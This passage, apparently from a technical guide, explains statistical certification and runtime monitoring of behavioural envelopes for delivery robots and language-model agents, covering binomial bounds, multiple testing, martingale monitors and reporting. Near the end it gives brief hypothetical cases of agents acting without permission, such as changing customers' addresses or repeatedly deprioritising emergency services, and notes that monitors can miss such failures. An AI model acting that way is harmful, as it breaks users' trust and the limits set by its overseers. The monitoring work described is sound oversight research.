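which means that k or fewer exits would still have had a probability of at least β. The true exit rate exceeds this bound with probability at most β. Statisticians know it as the Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934. It holds for any frozen set, including one that someone drew by hand.

With no exits, the condition becomes $(1-e)^M \ge \beta$. The table shows how many episodes the engineer needs for 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05).

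| Exit rate is below | Episodes needed with no exits | Episodes needed with one exit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Ruling out rare exits takes many episodes, but the number needed grows slowly with the required confidence. When no exits are observed, it grows with ln(1/β), so lowering β from 5 percent to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many episodes.

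A good envelope can easily fail a short test. If its true exit rate is 5 percent, it will get through 29 drives without an exit only 23 percent of the time. With 300 drives, the engineer can allow up to 21 exits and still conclude that the rate is below 10 percent, and the same envelope passes about 95 percent of the time. An envelope whose exit rate is exactly 10 percent will almost always fail, however many drives the engineer runs, so the engineer should calibrate the envelope at a lower α than the one they want to demonstrate.

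Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend this test for sets of states that a system might reach. They divided 3,000 simulated runs of a chaotic oscillator evenly between fitting a set and testing it. With β at one in a billion, this took 10 to 15 seconds and gave a bound of 1.8 percent on the exit rate. An earlier method that used all 3,000 runs for both purposes took 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5 percent. When only ten runs were used for testing, the bound rose to 87 percent. When only ten were used for fitting, the set was so small that the bound was 78 percent.

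Several papers on robot safety have derived such bounds from conformal prediction instead. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this is a mistake. If a run scores 1 for an exit and 0 otherwise, conformal prediction can only return the engineer's envelope or the trivial one, which contains every run. Suppose the true exit rate is 20 percent, and the method returns the engineer's envelope only if none of 29 runs exits. It then returns the trivial envelope 99.8 percent of the time, so its guarantee of 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence holds even though the engineer's envelope covers only 80 percent of runs.

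The objection is partly about interpretation, because both methods accept the same envelopes if the engineer sets the pass mark in advance and treats the trivial envelope as a failure. The numbers are wrong when the engineer counts the exits first and then chooses the conformal error rate to match. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) corrects for this with a union bound over every possible number of exits. In the paper's experiment with 1,500 fresh runs, the correction raised the average bound from 2.26 to 2.80 percent, so the binomial test is simpler and tighter.

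### When people react to the envelope

The binomial test remains valid even if pedestrians respond to the car or to the planner that uses the envelope. Every test drive takes place with the frozen planner running, so the count already reflects reactions such as stepping aside. Calibration at a fixed radius remains valid for the same reason.

The test must match the intended use. If the planner's vehicle stays parked during the test, the engineer measures a different exit rate from the one in use. The drives must also be independent, which they are not if the same pedestrian remembers a near miss from the day before. Later conditions must resemble those of the test, so an engineer can learn little about rain from thirty drives in one dry week. An engineer who widens the tube after a failed test needs to test the new tube on fresh episodes.

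### Trying several envelopes

Suppose an engineer tests ten tubes on separate drives, and all ten are too narrow. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates give this formula as the basic reason to correct for multiple tests.

The simplest correction divides the error probability by the number of candidate tubes. With ten tubes, each must pass at β = 0.005, which takes 51 drives without an exit instead of 29. All ten can share the same 51 drives if the robot's behavior doesn't depend on the tube. If a planner uses the tube, each tube needs its own 51 drives, 510 in total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, point out that the engineer may then choose any tube that passed, such as the smallest, without further correction.

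Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5 percent among the tubes. Before seeing any test data, the engineer orders the tubes, usually from widest to narrowest. The engineer then tests each in turn at the full 5 percent and stops at the first failure. A bad tube can pass only if the first bad tube in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5 percent.

This procedure can fail if it starts at a poor point. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) considers 59 thresholds for suppressing alarms in intensive care. At the lowest threshold, the system suppressed no alarms in 15 of 18 runs, so there were no data and the upper bound on the risk was 100 percent. A sequence of tests that starts there stops immediately, and an earlier version of the work certified none of 45 cases. The study therefore tests all 59 thresholds, each at 1/59 of the total error probability.

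### Why daily checks need a different test

A test before deployment can't detect later changes, so an operator will want to keep checking. But if the operator repeats an ordinary test after every drive and raises an alarm at the first significant result, each repetition adds to the probability of a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this problem to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception.

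Under repeated checks, an ordinary test's probability of a false alarm can reach 100 percent with unlimited data. In simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015), it was more than twice the intended level after 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false positive rate was far above 5 percent with the ordinary test and below 5 percent with a test designed for repeated checks.

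Tests of the second kind work like a series of bets. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the robot's exit probability has risen above 10 percent. A bettor starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on every drive. An exit doubles the money, and a drive that stays inside multiplies it by 8/9. If the exit probability is 10 percent, the average factor is

$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times \tfrac{8}{9}=1 ,$$

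so the bet is fair, and it loses money on average if exits are rarer. If five drives go inside, exit, exit, inside, exit, the bettor's wealth is 0.89, 1.78, 3.56, 3.16 and then 6.32 dollars.

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 dollars. If the exit probability, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 10 percent, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20 dollars. Fair or losing bets can't raise the expected wealth above the initial dollar, and it would be above a dollar if the bettor reached 20 dollars with probability greater than 1/20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality (1939), limits false alarms over the monitor's whole lifetime, however often the operator looks.

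A bettor's wealth over time in a fair game is called a test martingale, and the wealth at any one time is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the hypothesis being tested. The bettor above makes money in the long run only if the exit rate exceeds about 14.5 percent. Smaller stakes can detect smaller increases, so an operator who doesn't know how large a change to expect can divide the dollar among several bettors with different stakes and add up their wealth.

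If the exit rate jumps to 20 percent on the first day, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 dollars after about 70 drives. But the bettor loses nearly all of it during a long quiet period, so after 1,000 drives at an exit rate of 10 percent, the same jump would take about 900 drives to detect.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, avoids this by giving a new bettor a dollar before every drive. It raises an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold c. Since the expected total grows by at most one dollar per drive, the average time to a false alarm is at least c drives. The operator gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms in exchange for faster detection.

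### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

The monitor can also bet on scores rather than exits. For each new drive, it computes a conformal p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one. If the drives are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p is then fair, and the wealth grows when scores become unusually large. Monitors usually divide their wealth between bets on unusually large scores and bets on unusually small ones.

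Such a monitor reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. If the robot starts carrying lighter parcels and follows its path more closely, the scores fall and the monitor may raise an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by reweighting the calibration data. A classifier learns how the new conditions differ from the old ones, and calibration drives with light parcels get more weight. The p-values then stay uniform if the conditions have changed but the robot's behavior under given conditions has not.

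A second martingale monitors only the conditions. If both martingales raise an alarm, the new conditions probably differ too much from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale does, the agent's behavior under the same conditions has probably changed, for example because a wheel has worn.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 observations. The ordinary martingale raised alarms even though coverage had improved. The weighted martingale avoided these alarms, kept coverage at 90 percent and narrowed the prediction intervals. In tests on images, slight changes in brightness set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one, which did raise an alarm when the changes were severe.

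On three datasets, with a lifetime false alarm probability of 1 percent, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect harmful changes. A method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas that tests the exit rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The weights prevent unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection, since the unweighted martingale was about as fast. When the methods controlled the average time between false alarms instead of the lifetime probability, the advantage over testing exits was small or absent on two of the three datasets.

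An operator who has promised a certain exit rate may still prefer the slower method. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas found that ordinary conformal martingales reliably detected only sudden changes. Slow drift looked similar whether or not it was harmful, and the evidence of a shift could fade as the new behavior became normal. Weighting solves only part of this problem, because *WATCH* calls a shift "harmful" when the weights can't account for it, whether or not exits become more frequent.

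The theory also requires that each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The first versions of *WATCH* omitted this condition, and the authors corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample. Their experiments satisfy the condition, but an agent that adapts to its latest run generally would not.

### What a monitor misses without outcomes

Sometimes the operator sees the conditions of a run but not its outcome. A robot might report its load and the weather at departure but upload its positions only weeks later. A language-model agent's log shows that it issued a refund, but not whether the customer deserved one.

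A monitor that tracks only the conditions can detect that parcels have become heavier, but not that the robot now swerves more with the same parcels. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, include this kind of change in their bound on the risk after deployment, and note that no one can estimate its size without outcomes. A sharp fall in the effective sample size indicates that the old data poorly represent the new conditions. But they warn that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety," because the effective sample size can stay high while the behavior changes completely.

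Employees can supply the missing outcomes by reviewing a random sample of refunds. If they review 59 and find no mistakes, the error rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, as long as they judge correctly.

### What to report about an envelope

A statement such as "the envelope has 90 percent coverage" leaves out most of what a user needs. A usable report for the delivery robot might contain the following.

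| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of coverage | Whole drives, all 60 seconds at once |
| Policy version | Driving software 4.2, with the planner's radius fixed at 1.4 meters |
| Origin of the episodes | 300 daytime drives in June, including those that a supervisor halted |
| Assumption | The test drives are independent, and later drives take place under the same conditions |
| Result | 14 exits, so the exit rate is below 7.3 percent with 95 percent confidence |
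| Informativeness | The tube leaves 60 percent of the yard free for other vehicles |
| End of validity | Any software update, a change of radius, snow, or an alarm from the monitor |

The unit of coverage matters because covering 90 percent of seconds is very different from covering 90 percent of drives. Knowing where the episodes came from helps readers tell whether anyone removed awkward runs. The report should also include a measure of the envelope's size, because a trivial envelope that contains every possible behavior has no exits and passes every test in this section. Volume is one option, but the space left free is more useful to a planner.

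A language-model agent needs a longer list of versions because, as Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its users and its rules for refusing requests can all change after deployment. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate under the new conditions. If an outside company supplies the model and can update it without notice, the report should state how the operator would learn of an update.

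If the envelope adjusts itself during operation, a test of a frozen version applies only to that version. The report should then give the update rule and state that the guarantee is for long-run coverage.

### What an exit means

An exit means a run was unusual compared with the runs that set the threshold. It may indicate a fault, but most exits may be harmless. Suppose 1 percent of drives involve a fault, and 80 percent of faulty drives and 10 percent of healthy drives leave the envelope. Then only about one exit in 13 involves a fault.

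An exit also doesn't show how unusual the run was. In *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, Koning and van Meer (2026) propose reporting an e-value for each outcome instead. One version divides the new drive's score by the average score of all the drives, including the new one. Under exchangeability, this ratio averages one. If 99 calibration drives have an average score of 0.8 meters, a drive that strays 1.5 meters gets an e-value of 1.9 and one that strays 14 meters gets 15, although both leave a 1.4-meter tube. But the e-values depend heavily on the choice of score.

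A run inside the envelope can still be unacceptable. The envelope covers what the agent usually does, which may include clipping the flower bed or changing customers' addresses without asking. Calibrating only on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, because failed runs are not used in the calculation and may all stay inside the envelope. Someone also has to decide which runs were successful, and a run can complete its task and still do damage.

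To estimate how often the monitor misses failures, the engineer needs examples of failures. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent failures that were not used to design it, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of such failures. This bound applies only to failures of the kind in the sample.

An engineer can define a safe region in advance and compare the envelope with it. If every trajectory in the envelope is safe, the probability of a safe run is at least the envelope's coverage. If the envelope crosses an unsafe area, such as a flower bed the robot should avoid, the engineer knows where to look for unsafe behavior. The crossing doesn't prove that the robot drives there, because an envelope may contain trajectories that the robot never takes.

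This reply is sound, but the safety argument then depends mostly on the safe region. A 90 percent envelope inside that region guarantees only that 90 percent of runs are safe, which is too few if an unsafe run could injure someone. The engineer can get a stronger result by applying the binomial test directly to the safe region. If none of 2,995 independent runs leaves it, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of an unsafe run is below 0.1 percent. This may be the only option for a language-model agent, because no one can list the contents of its envelope.

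Defining the safe region is also hard. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral envelope" for the limits that written standards set on a whole sequence of actions, rather than for a set built from past runs. In one example, an agent managing a mobile network repeatedly lowers the priority of emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a required recovery time. A safe region that limits each action separately would contain this run, and so would a calibrated envelope if the agent had done this often enough in past runs. According to Lotfi and colleagues, most agent benchmarks do not concretely state the rules the agent should follow.
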